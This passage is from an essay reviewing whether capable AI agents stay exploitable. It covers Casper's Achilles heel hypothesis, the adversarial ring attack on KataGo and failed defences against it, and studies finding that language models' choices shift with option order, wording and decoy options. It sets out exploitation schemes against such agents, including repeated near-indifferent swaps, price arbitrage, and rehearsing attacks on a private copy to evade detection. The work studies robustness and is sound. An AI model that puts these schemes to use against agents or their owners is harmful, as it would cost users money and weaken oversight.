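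A weaker form of this restriction is common. Developers usually train a language model, freeze it and release it, and the model can't rewrite itself before the next release. It may be able to reason around a flaw during a conversation, but if it keeps no memory between conversations, it has to do so again each time. An exploiter who finds the flaw the day after release can use it until the developers correct it.

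Yudkowsky also accepts that an agent might look incoherent because it uses a rule better than probability theory and expected utility. To profit from this, an outsider would have to know the rule and find that it led to something like the taxi loop. It is hard to see how a rule that led to such a loop could be better.

### Unfamiliar situations, expensive computing and deliberate incoherence

Later discussion of the Arbital page produced three more exceptions. One is that no training process can test an agent in every situation it might face. The agent may behave incoherently in a situation very different from anything in its training, even if its behaviour elsewhere is faultless.

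Training across a wide enough range of situations might prevent such a flaw by producing an agent that explicitly calculates expected utilities. It would keep doing so in new situations, although nobody could be sure what it would prefer there. Some agents may turn out this way, but an exploiter can search for an unfamiliar situation instead of waiting for one to arise by chance, as researchers did with Go programs that could beat any human.

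An agent may also leave a flaw in place because computing is expensive. Suppose the flaw costs it one cent per hundred choices, and checking each choice costs a tenth of a cent. Checking a hundred choices would cost ten cents to save one cent, so a sensible agent would skip the checks. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, those checks would cost a tenth of a cent, and the agent would run them.

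Designers could keep the flaw in place by charging their agents an artificially high price for computing, perhaps because they think agents that use few resources are safer. But charging the real price would often make an agent more competitive, so designers would be strongly tempted to do that instead. Cheaper computing also helps the exploiter, who can test more offers on more copies of the agent for the same money.

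Finally, designers may want an agent to stay incoherent because they don't know an acceptable way to make it coherent. If they can't settle on one moral theory, for example, they might have the agent pick a theory at random for each decision. Suppose the agent manages a charity's budget and is equally likely to pick either of two theories. Under one theory, it would pay a $100 fee to move a grant from an animal shelter to a hospital, and under the other, it would pay $100 to move the grant back. An intermediary who keeps offering to move the grant will succeed half the time and collect $500 on average from ten offers.

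However, the agent might not stay this way. While following one theory, it could rewrite itself to follow that theory permanently, or find a compromise that ranks above paying the fees under both theories. Competition could also force the designers to give up the arrangement if it wasted enough money. Thornley's agents, which have deliberate gaps in their preferences, would face less of this pressure because his rule already stops them from making trades that guarantee a loss.

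### Does full protection pay for itself?

Bales accepts that optimisation will probably make AI systems less exploitable, but he doubts that it will make them completely immune. Removing every inconsistency has limited benefits, since many flaws will never be exploited and coherence doesn't stop fraud or threats. It also takes work that developers could put into something else, such as making the agent better at finance, which would protect it from traders who understand the market better than it does.

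Let *p* be the chance that somebody exploits a flaw in a given year, *L* the loss if they do, and *C* the cost of repairing it. Over *T* years, the repair is worth making if

T × p × L > C

Suppose a flaw gives an agent a one in 10,000 chance each year of losing $1 million, and repairing it costs $10,000. The repair saves the agent an average of $100 a year, so it takes a century to pay for itself.

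But *p* can change quickly. An agent that estimates it from its own history will set it far too low if an exploiter has just learned about the flaw. Bales leaves open that access to an AI system's source code might make exploitation more likely. Also, if a developer sells a million copies of the program, the total expected loss is $100 million a year, and a single $10,000 repair fixes every copy. A developer who cares about its customers' losses would make that repair immediately. Bales's case against full immunity is therefore more convincing for a one-off agent than for mass-produced software.

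Coherence also takes a lot of computation. An agent that keeps track of 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible states of the world to consider, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bales notes that some researchers conclude from problems like this that we shouldn't expect AI systems even to act as if they maximised expected utility. He thinks this goes too far, because an agent can group similar states together or settle for an approximation.

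Avoiding one particular loop also takes much less computing than becoming fully coherent, and the memory that stops the taxi loop takes hardly any. Although limited computing is a good reason to expect some incoherence in every agent, it gives little reason to expect the obvious kind.

Bales also considers whether greater intelligence might make agents more exploitable. Researchers have observed that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. This may be because more intelligent creatures draw finer distinctions, and so have more preferences that could conflict. Ten options contain 120 sets of three in which preferences could be circular, and 100 options contain 161,700. But an agent that gives each option a fixed score and compares the scores can't have circular preferences, however many options it has. Researchers can measure whether AI models become more consistent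 as they become more capable.

### Boards that vote by majority

To support his doubts, Bales points to company boards. Companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every director's own ranking is in order. Three directors might rank three suppliers like this:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
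| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Bales presumes that boards keep majority voting because exploitation rarely causes them serious trouble, or because the benefits of voting this way outweigh the harm.

Suppose the company uses supplier Y, and a consultant charges $10,000 to arrange each change. The consultant could sell the board a switch to X, then one to Z, then one back to Y, with two directors in favour each time. This would rarely work, partly because such circles are fairly uncommon. Each director can rank three suppliers in six ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and only 12 of them produce a circle. If the rankings were random, a circle would occur in one decision in 18.

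Directors also remember the last meeting, so when the consultant proposed going back to Y, they would notice that they had already spent $20,000 on leaving it. They could adopt a rule against reopening settled questions, which is much easier than giving up majority voting. An AI system with the same circular preferences but no memory of its earlier decisions would lack this protection.

The chair can exploit the board's circular preferences more easily than the consultant can, and without charging anyone. A chair who wants Y first asks the board to choose between X and Z. Z wins, and then Y beats Z. A chair who wants X starts with Y against Z. Y wins, and then X beats Y. Directors who vote for the option they prefer each time will end up with the chair's choice. This supports Bales, because the flaw is predictable and has real consequences, and competition between companies hasn't removed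 it.

But companies are a limited guide to AI. A company with a good product can survive many bad votes, so competition puts little pressure on any particular voting rule, whereas a developer can put an AI system through the same kind of decision a million times in training and correct the system each time. The comparison with boards works better for flaws that rarely come up in training.

### Casper's Achilles heels

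Casper calls his proposal the Achilles heel hypothesis. It holds that even a superintelligent system could have lasting flaws that lead it to make obviously bad decisions when an adversary sets up the situation. He defines these flaws by four properties:

- Implantability: design or training can introduce the flaw.
- Stability: the flaw remains in the system over time.
- Impairment: the flaw causes failures in certain unusual situations.
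- Subtlety: the flaw does little or no harm in typical situations.

A subtle flaw that impairs an agent could survive the process Yudkowsky describes. If the flaw causes trouble only in situations that an adversary has to construct, it won't cause visible losses in ordinary use that would lead designers or training to remove it.

Casper explains how ordinary training might introduce some of these flaws. A system that learns only from what happened after its choices will tend to become an evidential reasoner. In Newcomb's problem, it learns that taking only the opaque box is usually followed by a million dollars. If it also learns from what it would have received by choosing differently, it will tend to become a causal reasoner, because in each comparison taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. A developer might choose either method for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

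Teaching could introduce other flaws. Casper imagines a system that has learned statistics mainly from frequentist textbooks, which treat probabilities as long-run frequencies and avoid assigning them to an unknown fixed amount. Someone gives it one of two envelopes and truthfully says that both contain at least $8 and that one contains twice as much as the other. The system reasons that if its envelope contains *X* dollars, the other is equally likely to contain 2*X* or *X*/2, which averages

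½ × 2X + ½ × X/2 = 1.25X

Switching therefore seems to gain the agent at least a quarter of $8, or $2, so it pays $1 to switch. The same reasoning applies to the new envelope, so it pays another $1 to switch back.

This flaw probably wouldn't last in a capable agent. Casper admits that the system could get the right answer by noticing that the situation is symmetric, and he lists the flaw among those that may be unstable. After two switches, the system would have its original envelope and $2 less, a loss as easy to notice as the taxi passenger's. A causal reasoner's weakness in the predictor game is more likely to last, because remembering past losses doesn't fix it.

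In the comments on *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, the post that introduces Casper's paper, a reader suggested keeping a secret stock of paradoxes as a last defence against a hostile AI. Someone replied that an AI vulnerable to such puzzles would probably get stuck on one on its own, and that the more worrying AIs are those the puzzles don't hinder. That seems right for puzzles an agent can come across by thinking, but it is less convincing for the predictor game, which requires someone else to fill the boxes.

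### Would a successor have the same flaw?

Casper concedes that a system might fix some of these flaws just by learning about them, perhaps by reading his paper. He also says most of them won't carry over by default to other agents the system builds. If developers introduced a flaw through special training, the system may not repeat that training when it builds a successor.

An agent can also use its own decision rule to choose a better one. In one example, smoking is harmless but is a sign of a dangerous genetic lesion. An evidential reasoner that expected to face the choice of whether to smoke would rewrite itself beforehand as a causal reasoner, so that it could smoke.

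A causal reasoner also has a reason to change, because refusing boxes now would affect how sellers predict its choices from now on. But it can't affect a prediction that a seller has already made, so it sees no advantage in becoming an agent that refuses that seller's boxes. A seller who copied the program and made her predictions before it changed might therefore still be able to exploit it afterwards.

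An agent with circular preferences may see any particular repair as a mistake. Bales points out that a successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of the original agent's preferences, and may spend resources on things the original agent didn't want. If the taxi passenger designs a successor that ranks San Jose first, San Francisco second and Berkeley last, the successor will pay to get from Berkeley to San Jose, although the passenger prefers Berkeley. Breaking the circle elsewhere would go against one of the passenger's other preferences.

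The successor could avoid this by being indifferent between the three cities. It would then never pay to go against the passenger's preferences, though it wouldn't act on them either. Or it could keep all three preferences and refuse to return to a city with less money than it had there before. Grace expects reformed agents to stay fairly close to their original preferences. For example, an agent that was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls would be more likely to settle on twelve than to want something completely different. She isn't sure that a truly incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards, but guesses that in practice such agents often do.

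*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives a more general reason for an AI system to leave itself as it is. Humans worry that they won't be able to make a more capable AI share their goals, and an AI considering self-improvement has the same problem. Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and gives a more capable successor a copy of its goal. If the goal counts only the paper clips that the AI itself produces, the successor will care only about the ones it makes, and the two will compete for the same resources. Salib thinks an AI that modifies its own code also faces this problem.

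In his view, whether an AI will improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and making the improved system share its goals. If it gains the first two before the third, it will probably hold back. It could then know about a flaw and be able to remove it, but decide the risk was too great. But most of the repairs discussed here are much smaller than the improvements he has in mind. An agent has little reason to fear keeping a list of its past trades, though replacing its decision rule could change its behaviour in ways it can't foresee. The developers could also make the repair even if the agent didn't want it.

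### When would a predictable flaw last?

An outsider who predicts a flaw can exploit it only if it is still there when the time comes. All of the following would have to be true:

- The outsider can find the flaw, whether through theory, by testing a copy or by dealing with the agent repeatedly.
- The flaw has caused few visible losses so far, or the losses have fallen on people who can't repair it.
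- Those who could remove the flaw don't know about it, can't remove it, don't want to, or expect the repair to cost more than it saves.
- The exploiter can act before that changes.

Circular preferences about everyday purchases would soon cause visible losses, and a simple record of past trades would prevent most of those losses. By contrast, a causal decision rule in a frozen program could meet all four conditions. The exploiter's goal also affects how soon they can finish. The agent and its developers would have many chances to notice a scheme that takes a cent at a time, but no such chance if the exploiter needed only one trade to get something irreplaceable.

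Yudkowsky, Bales and Casper disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they have different agents in mind. Bales expects systems roughly as capable as humans to be approximately coherent, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. He suggests that these situations might include most of their dealings with people. Yudkowsky's claim is about agents with "sufficient" optimisation, which could be a far higher level. Casper includes superintelligent systems, but he accepts that most of the flaws he describes wouldn't pass to their successors by default.

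Yudkowsky, Bales and Casper mainly disagree about how hard a capable agent would look for flaws that have never harmed it. Yudkowsky expects the agent to find and remove in advance any flaw that humans could predict. Bales thinks much of this effort would be more useful elsewhere, and Casper thinks some flaws could survive even in an agent that is extremely good at achieving its goals. Researchers could test this by giving a capable system time and a reason to examine itself, and then letting people try to exploit it.

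Casper says he would be wrong if evidence showed that people could rarely or never build systems with such flaws at or above the human level. Yudkowsky's claim on Arbital is harder to refute, because if somebody found a damaging flaw in a very capable agent, Yudkowsky could answer that the agent wasn't sufficiently optimised. To test the claim fairly, he or someone else would have to say beforehand how much optimisation is enough.

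## What does the defeat of superhuman Go programs show?

Nobody has said how much optimisation Yudkowsky's claim requires, but the best Go programs have had a great deal. KataGo, a freely available program, learned Go by playing against itself and became stronger than the best professionals. In 2022, researchers tested whether it still had a weakness an outsider could use. They found one, and human players have since learned to use it too.

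### How the researchers found the weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. It also searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of continuations it tries.

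In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing copies of themselves, but the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It couldn't change KataGo or read the numbers inside its network. But it could show the network any position and see which moves KataGo was likely to play, and it used those predictions when searching ahead.

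The adversary would have learned very little from losing every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary began to win consistently, and later gave KataGo more and more search. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary needed about 200 million training steps to reliably beat KataGo playing without search, and another 300 million to reliably beat it when it used 4,096 visits per move.

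The first trick the researchers discovered took little computing and was easy to block. An adversary trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo took one corner of the board, left a few stones in KataGo's territory and passed its turn. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer scoring rules the stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Some Go players doubted that it was a real weakness, because human players would have scored the same board as a win for KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

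Training against the patched program produced a more serious attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
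| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. More search makes the attack succeed less often but doesn't stop it.

### A weak player with a winning pattern

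The adversary is bad at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records two games in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points. A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals who would easily beat the novice. This circle resembles the taxi passenger's, but it concerns who beats whom and doesn't require any player to have circular preferences.

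People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a skilled amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help against the strongest program available on a popular Go server. He won 14 games out of 15. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

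As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used these weaknesses before 2022, although enthusiasts and professionals had been practising with KataGo since 2019. So humans needed a program to find the flaw, but they could then understand it well enough to base a plan on it. This supports Yudkowsky's claim only to a limited extent, because an exploiter can use a program too.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

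KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it on the problem in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from positions containing a ring under attack, and the share grew as players found other kinds of ring. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as before, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

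In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was Wu's method, which by then had run for longer. For the second, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's training games played against the latest adversary. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

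| Defence | New attack | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
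| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture.

Each round of training worked well against the adversary the defender had just met, but Tseng and colleagues found that this success didn't carry over to new rings, even ones so similar that a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. An amateur captures the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. The new attacks on the first two defences needed between 5% and 26% of the computing used for the defended program.

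The defences made some attacks harder, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows. But the program that had gone through nine rounds lost about two games in three to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits, so better protection seems to have made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play. Bales's doubt about whether full protection is worth its drawbacks applies even in a game where the only aim is to beat an opponent.

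Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in learning through self-play. A program that only plays opponents with the same blind spot gains little from building or attacking rings, so it never loses by misjudging them. This kind of flaw fits Casper's Achilles heel hypothesis because it does almost no harm until someone deliberately exploits it.

### Results since 2024

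*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes networks that mix the two designs, and finds that one of them evaluates rings better than a conventional network does. Tseng and colleagues call the same design more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo's *Extra Networks* download page mentions continued training in 2025 to fix blind spots and misjudged positions.

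KataGo's first official version that supports transformers came out in July 2026, and its main training run began switching to them in August. The developers report that the new networks are stronger and more efficient than the old ones. Neither this report nor an earlier transformer's loss of 78% of its games to an attack shows whether the new networks handle rings correctly. Greater strength didn't remove the flaw before, and the earlier transformer was trained with much less compute and had no special training against rings.

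In a match that same July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one after receiving a two-stone advantage, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months, but he won the deciding game through calm territorial play, and said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. KataGo's lead over the best humans may therefore be smaller than many people assumed. Even so, Shin received two stones, whereas Pelrine, an amateur who knew the ring attack, could give KataGo nine.

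Researchers have also looked for weaknesses outside Go. Before the KataGo attack, Gleave and others had trained adversaries to beat simulated humanoid robots, but those robots performed below human level, so their failures might have come from a lack of ability. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations a program handles badly and doesn't require training an adversary. It works with many kinds of program and could find weaknesses with much less computation. Some training methods aim to produce strategies that no opponent can exploit. They have produced programs that beat professionals at poker, and a related method has scaled to the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying such methods in Go.

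### Is this incoherence?

One reading of KataGo's defeat is that its estimates conflict with its aim. It chooses moves to win, yet it helps build the ring that will lose it the game. A bookmaker who knew the pattern could sell KataGo a bet on its own victory for 99 cents, paying $1 if it won. At 4,096 visits, KataGo wins about 3% of these games, so the bookmaker would make an average of 96 cents per game.

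That alone doesn't show incoherence, because a perfectly consistent forecaster who was wrong about rings would take the same bet. The case for incoherence depends on Go having no hidden information. Whether KataGo can save the ring follows from the rules and the stones on the board. KataGo's 99% estimate therefore conflicts with information it already has, much as the agent in Yudkowsky's mathematical example assigned inconsistent probabilities to a claim and its consequence. But by this standard every miscalculation is incoherent, including every mistake a human makes at Go, and no agent with limited computing power could meet it.

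The other reading, that KataGo lacks a skill, fits better, because KataGo ranks winning above losing throughout and the attack doesn't rely on its ranking any outcomes inconsistently. Tseng and colleagues describe the failure in roughly these terms, as an inability to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn to recognise. KataGo resembles an investor who loses money to somebody with a better understanding of the market, except that the adversary is much worse at Go than KataGo and wins by exploiting how KataGo plays.

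If misjudging a ring does count as incoherence, KataGo appears to be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, since people can use the flaw to beat it. He could reply that KataGo falls under his exception for powerful systems that cannot change themselves. A general agent that could study its own defeats might find and remove such a flaw.

If KataGo only lacks a skill, Yudkowsky's claim about incoherence survives but is less reassuring. A purchasing agent with perfectly consistent preferences might still misjudge one unusual kind of contract, and an outsider who discovered this could get it to sign away its owner's money. Such a flaw could also be harder to repair than a conflict in preferences. A record of past trades stops a loop whatever goods are in it, but after learning to defend one ring, KataGo was still vulnerable to the next.

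On either reading, the attack is evidence about whether optimisation removes behaviour that causes losses. As one would expect, self-play did not remove the flaw while it was causing almost no losses. More surprisingly, the flaw was still there about 17 months after Wu began training against it, when everyone involved could see the losses. However, he devoted well under 1% of practice games to the problem, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make attacks too computationally demanding to find.

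### Practice against a frozen copy

The adversary could lose as many games as it needed to. KataGo didn't learn from those games, remember its opponent or refuse to play again. The researchers had their own copy, so there was no separate owner who might have noticed thousands of strange games and intervened.

This matters a great deal if an attack takes many attempts to find. Suppose an exploiter needs *N* attempts and each has a chance *d* of alerting the target or its owner. The chance of finishing unnoticed is

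(1 − d)ᴺ

An exploiter who makes a million attempts, each with a one in 100,000 chance of detection, has about a one in 22,000 chance of never being detected. With a private copy, the chance of detection is zero, so the exploiter can practise until something works and then approach the real target with a finished plan. Pelrine needed only a handful of games against the server's program because the adversary had already found a strategy that worked.

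The attack can work even if the copy differs from the target. Without further training, the KataGo adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine did much better, winning six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary planned its moves as if it were still facing KataGo, while Pelrine understood the strategy and could adapt it. Keeping a system's code secret therefore gives limited protection if a similar system is public.

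A target that changes is harder to practise against. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early version of KataGo worked poorly on later ones, and they had to do a good deal of new training to attack the May 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, but they didn't test this. A general agent might protect itself in a similar way by remembering who had beaten it and declining to deal with them again.

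An agent that understands language might also be able to use advice, such as a warning about the ring attack that it reads before its first game. KataGo can't use an explanation, as a human novice could, and has to learn from examples. An agent that had read the warning would still have to recognise each new ring as a case the warning covered, which KataGo failed to do even after training on many examples. Go also limits an attacker to the legal moves each turn, whereas someone dealing with a general agent can propose almost anything.

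## How consistent are the choices of current AI models?

Researchers test language models for inconsistency much as psychologists test people. They ask a model to choose between options or to price them, then check whether its answers contradict one another.

### Twelve models choose between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the return might vary. One question offered a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. Neither answer is wrong, so the choice shows how the model weighs extra return against extra risk.

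The model had to reply with a single letter. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. For seven models that anyone can download, Buchanan and Foster read the scores of "A" and "B" directly. For five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly repeated each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers. They also asked most questions with the two portfolios swapped, and averaged the results.

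They scored every model from 0 to 1 on six tests.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | It prefers a portfolio with more return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference before preferring it | 1.000 | 1.000 |
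| Transitivity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | When A and B are the same portfolio, it is equally likely to pick either letter | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Its odds of choosing X over Y stay the same when a third portfolio, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Completeness here is a weaker requirement than the completeness axiom, since a model meets it by naming either portfolio, whether or not it can compare the two.

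Four of the twelve models never produced a cycle, and all but one scored at least 0.957 for transitivity. The exception, a small Anthropic model called Claude 4.5 Haiku, produced a cycle about one time in seven. The taxi driver's scheme would therefore earn very little from most of these models. If 2% of the possible sets of three portfolios form a cycle, an exploiter has to test about 50 sets to find one, and the model must then pay enough at each step to make the search worthwhile.

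### The order of the options

The models did much worse when A and B were the same portfolio. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1, which means they nearly always picked the same letter. This does no damage by itself, because both letters lead to the same investment.

But position also affected choices between different portfolios. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven downloadable models picked the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. It happened 14% of the time when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42% of the time when the researchers had chosen two portfolios of about equal value to the model.

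The transitivity scores don't show this, because Buchanan and Foster averaged the two orders before looking for cycles. Averaging is a sensible way to learn what a model prefers, but an exploiter who presents the options can choose whichever order works better.

Suppose a model holds a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%. It rates a portfolio with a 9% return and a standard deviation of 25% about equally good, and when two options are this close it takes the one listed first. An exploiter lists the 9% portfolio first, and the model swaps. The exploiter then offers a portfolio with a 9.9% return and a standard deviation of 31%, again listed first, and the model swaps again. It now has a slightly lower return and slightly more risk than it started with.

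More swaps like this could leave the model with a 9% return and a standard deviation of 35%. It would probably refuse to go there in a single swap, since no model in the study preferred a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher standard deviation. The exploiter avoids that refusal by offering only close choices, as with the hundred cups of coffee.

Buchanan and Foster's estimates give a rough idea of how close the choices have to be. In Qwen 3 (14B), made by the Chinese company Alibaba, listing a portfolio first raises its score relative to the other by 1.38 on average. An extra percentage point of return raises it by about 0.63. First place is therefore worth roughly

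1.38 / 0.63 ≈ 2.2 percentage points of return

The exploiter can't rely on this average for every menu, though, because the effect varies with the portfolios on offer. Google's Gemma 4 tended to favour the second option rather than the first. In a smaller Qwen model, the direction of the effect depended on which pairs the researchers sampled. An exploiter would need to test the particular offers in advance, which is easy with a copy of the agent.

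### Adding an inferior option

An exploiter can also add an option that nobody should want. In the last of the six tests, this changed the odds between the two original portfolios, sometimes by a lot. If adding the third portfolio multiplies or divides those odds by *r*, the score for that menu is

2 / (1 + r)

so Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 15-fold, and the best model's 0.920 to a change of about 17%.

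Whether this changes the decision depends on how close the choice was. A model that picks X over Y 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the added option divides those odds by 15, the chance of X falls to 9%. With the same change in odds, a model that had picked X 99.9% of the time would still pick it about 98.5% of the time. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences isn't, and that this instability affects choices only when a model is nearly indifferent between the options.

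### Wording, context and reasoning

Rewording the question had a similar effect. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios into a compact list, their estimate of risk aversion in one of Meta's Llama models fell by a factor of about 60. That model had only weak preferences, so an exploiter couldn't reliably predict any single answer. The difference was more consistent in Ministral 3, which was less than half as averse to risk under either alternative wording. Someone who could choose the wording might sell such a model a safe portfolio with one description and a risky one with another.

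In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for larger conflicts, between the principles a model states and the choices it makes. For example, they asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether an autonomous car should swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians. Across 23 such sets of questions, a GPT model's chance of following a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the specific cases. For a Gemini model, the average difference was 36 points. Not all of this is incoherence. One general question was whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the follow-up was which of two people the model itself would like, so a model could consistently answer the two differently.

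The single-letter method captures a model's first reaction, so Buchanan and Foster also asked four small models to explain their thinking before choosing. The estimated position effect grew in all four, and in one it changed direction. Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves, but not by enough to offset the larger position effect. In the Llama model, the advantage of being listed first rose from the equivalent of about 4.5 points of return to about 14.

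Models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (their adjustable internal numbers) may not be representative of large models trained to reason at length. The main study deliberately left out such reasoning models. It also used a fresh session for each question, so the model owned nothing and had no record of past trades that it could use to stop a chain of swaps.

### Prices that don't match exchange values

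Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked for dollar amounts instead of letters. Each question began with a description of what a user wanted, such as a cheap flight or a spacious apartment. Some questions asked for the most the user would pay for one item. Others showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be equally happy with either.

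If the same valuations lie behind both kinds of answer, the amounts must agree. Let U(*x*) and U(*y*) be the most the user would pay for items *x* and *y*, which are on sale at prices *p* and *q*. The price of *y* should then be able to rise by

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

before the user stops caring which item they get. A negative result means that the price of *y* has to fall.

Ford and colleagues put 300 questions to each of six models, 15 times each, and looked for a set of valuations that would fit each model's average answers. They found none for any model. Even the best-fitting valuations missed by 1.6% to 6.1% of typical prices for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. When they compared answers to the two kinds of question directly, the answers differed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In a few cases, up to an eighth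 of the comparisons for one model, the model clearly favoured one offer under one kind of question and the opposite offer under the other.

Somebody could exploit such a mismatch. Suppose an agent prices item A at $300 and item B at $250, so it should pay at most $50 to swap B for A. But when asked about the swap itself, it says it would pay $79. The exploiter starts with an agent that owns B.

1. The agent pays $79 to swap B for A.
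2. It sells A to the exploiter for $300.
3. It buys B back for $250.

The agent has B again and is $29 poorer, since 79 + 250 − 300 = 29. If it had valued the swap at only $20, the exploiter could have run the trades in the opposite direction, starting with an agent that owns A. The agent would accept B and $20 for A, sell B for $250 and buy A back for $300, losing $30. In general, the loss per round is the difference between the swap value and the price gap.

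The agent always prefers A to B, so its ranking is consistent, and a test for cycles that asked only which item it preferred would find nothing wrong. To exploit the agent, someone has to ask it for amounts. The agent must also be willing to sell at the price it would pay, and must not compare the three deals.

The models in this study judged a user's preferences, not their own, so the results don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent. Ford and colleagues also couldn't tell which of the conflicting answers was closer to what a real user would say. But a shopping assistant that made trades based on these answers would lose its user's money, and the exploiter would gain just as much.

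They also tested whether the values a model gave to small steps added up to the value it gave to the whole change. They divided a change in one feature, such as an apartment's floor area, into as many as 16 steps. With GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the two values differed by an average of 8% of the price for two steps and 36% for 16. All six models had larger errors with 8 or 16 steps than with two. An exploiter who could choose whether to offer a change all at once or in steps could use this discrepancy, although the test covered only four such changes.

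### Can picking the likeliest answer cause a cycle?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that such conflicts follow from how language models produce text. A model that is unsure how to answer spreads its probability over several answers, then writes the most likely one or picks one at random according to the probabilities. An ideally rational agent would weigh all the possibilities together before choosing.

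Goldstein imagines a model that is unsure how to rank three actions, A, B and C. It gives 40% to the order ABC and 20% each to BCA, CAB and CBA. Asked to choose between A and B, it picks A, because the orders that put A ahead of B total 60%. For the same reason, it picks B over C and C over A, so its choices form a circle like those of the company board that votes by majority.

Bets can go wrong in the same way. Suppose A and B are now claims that can't both be true, and the model is evaluating three estimates of how likely they are.

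| Weight the model gives the opinion | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
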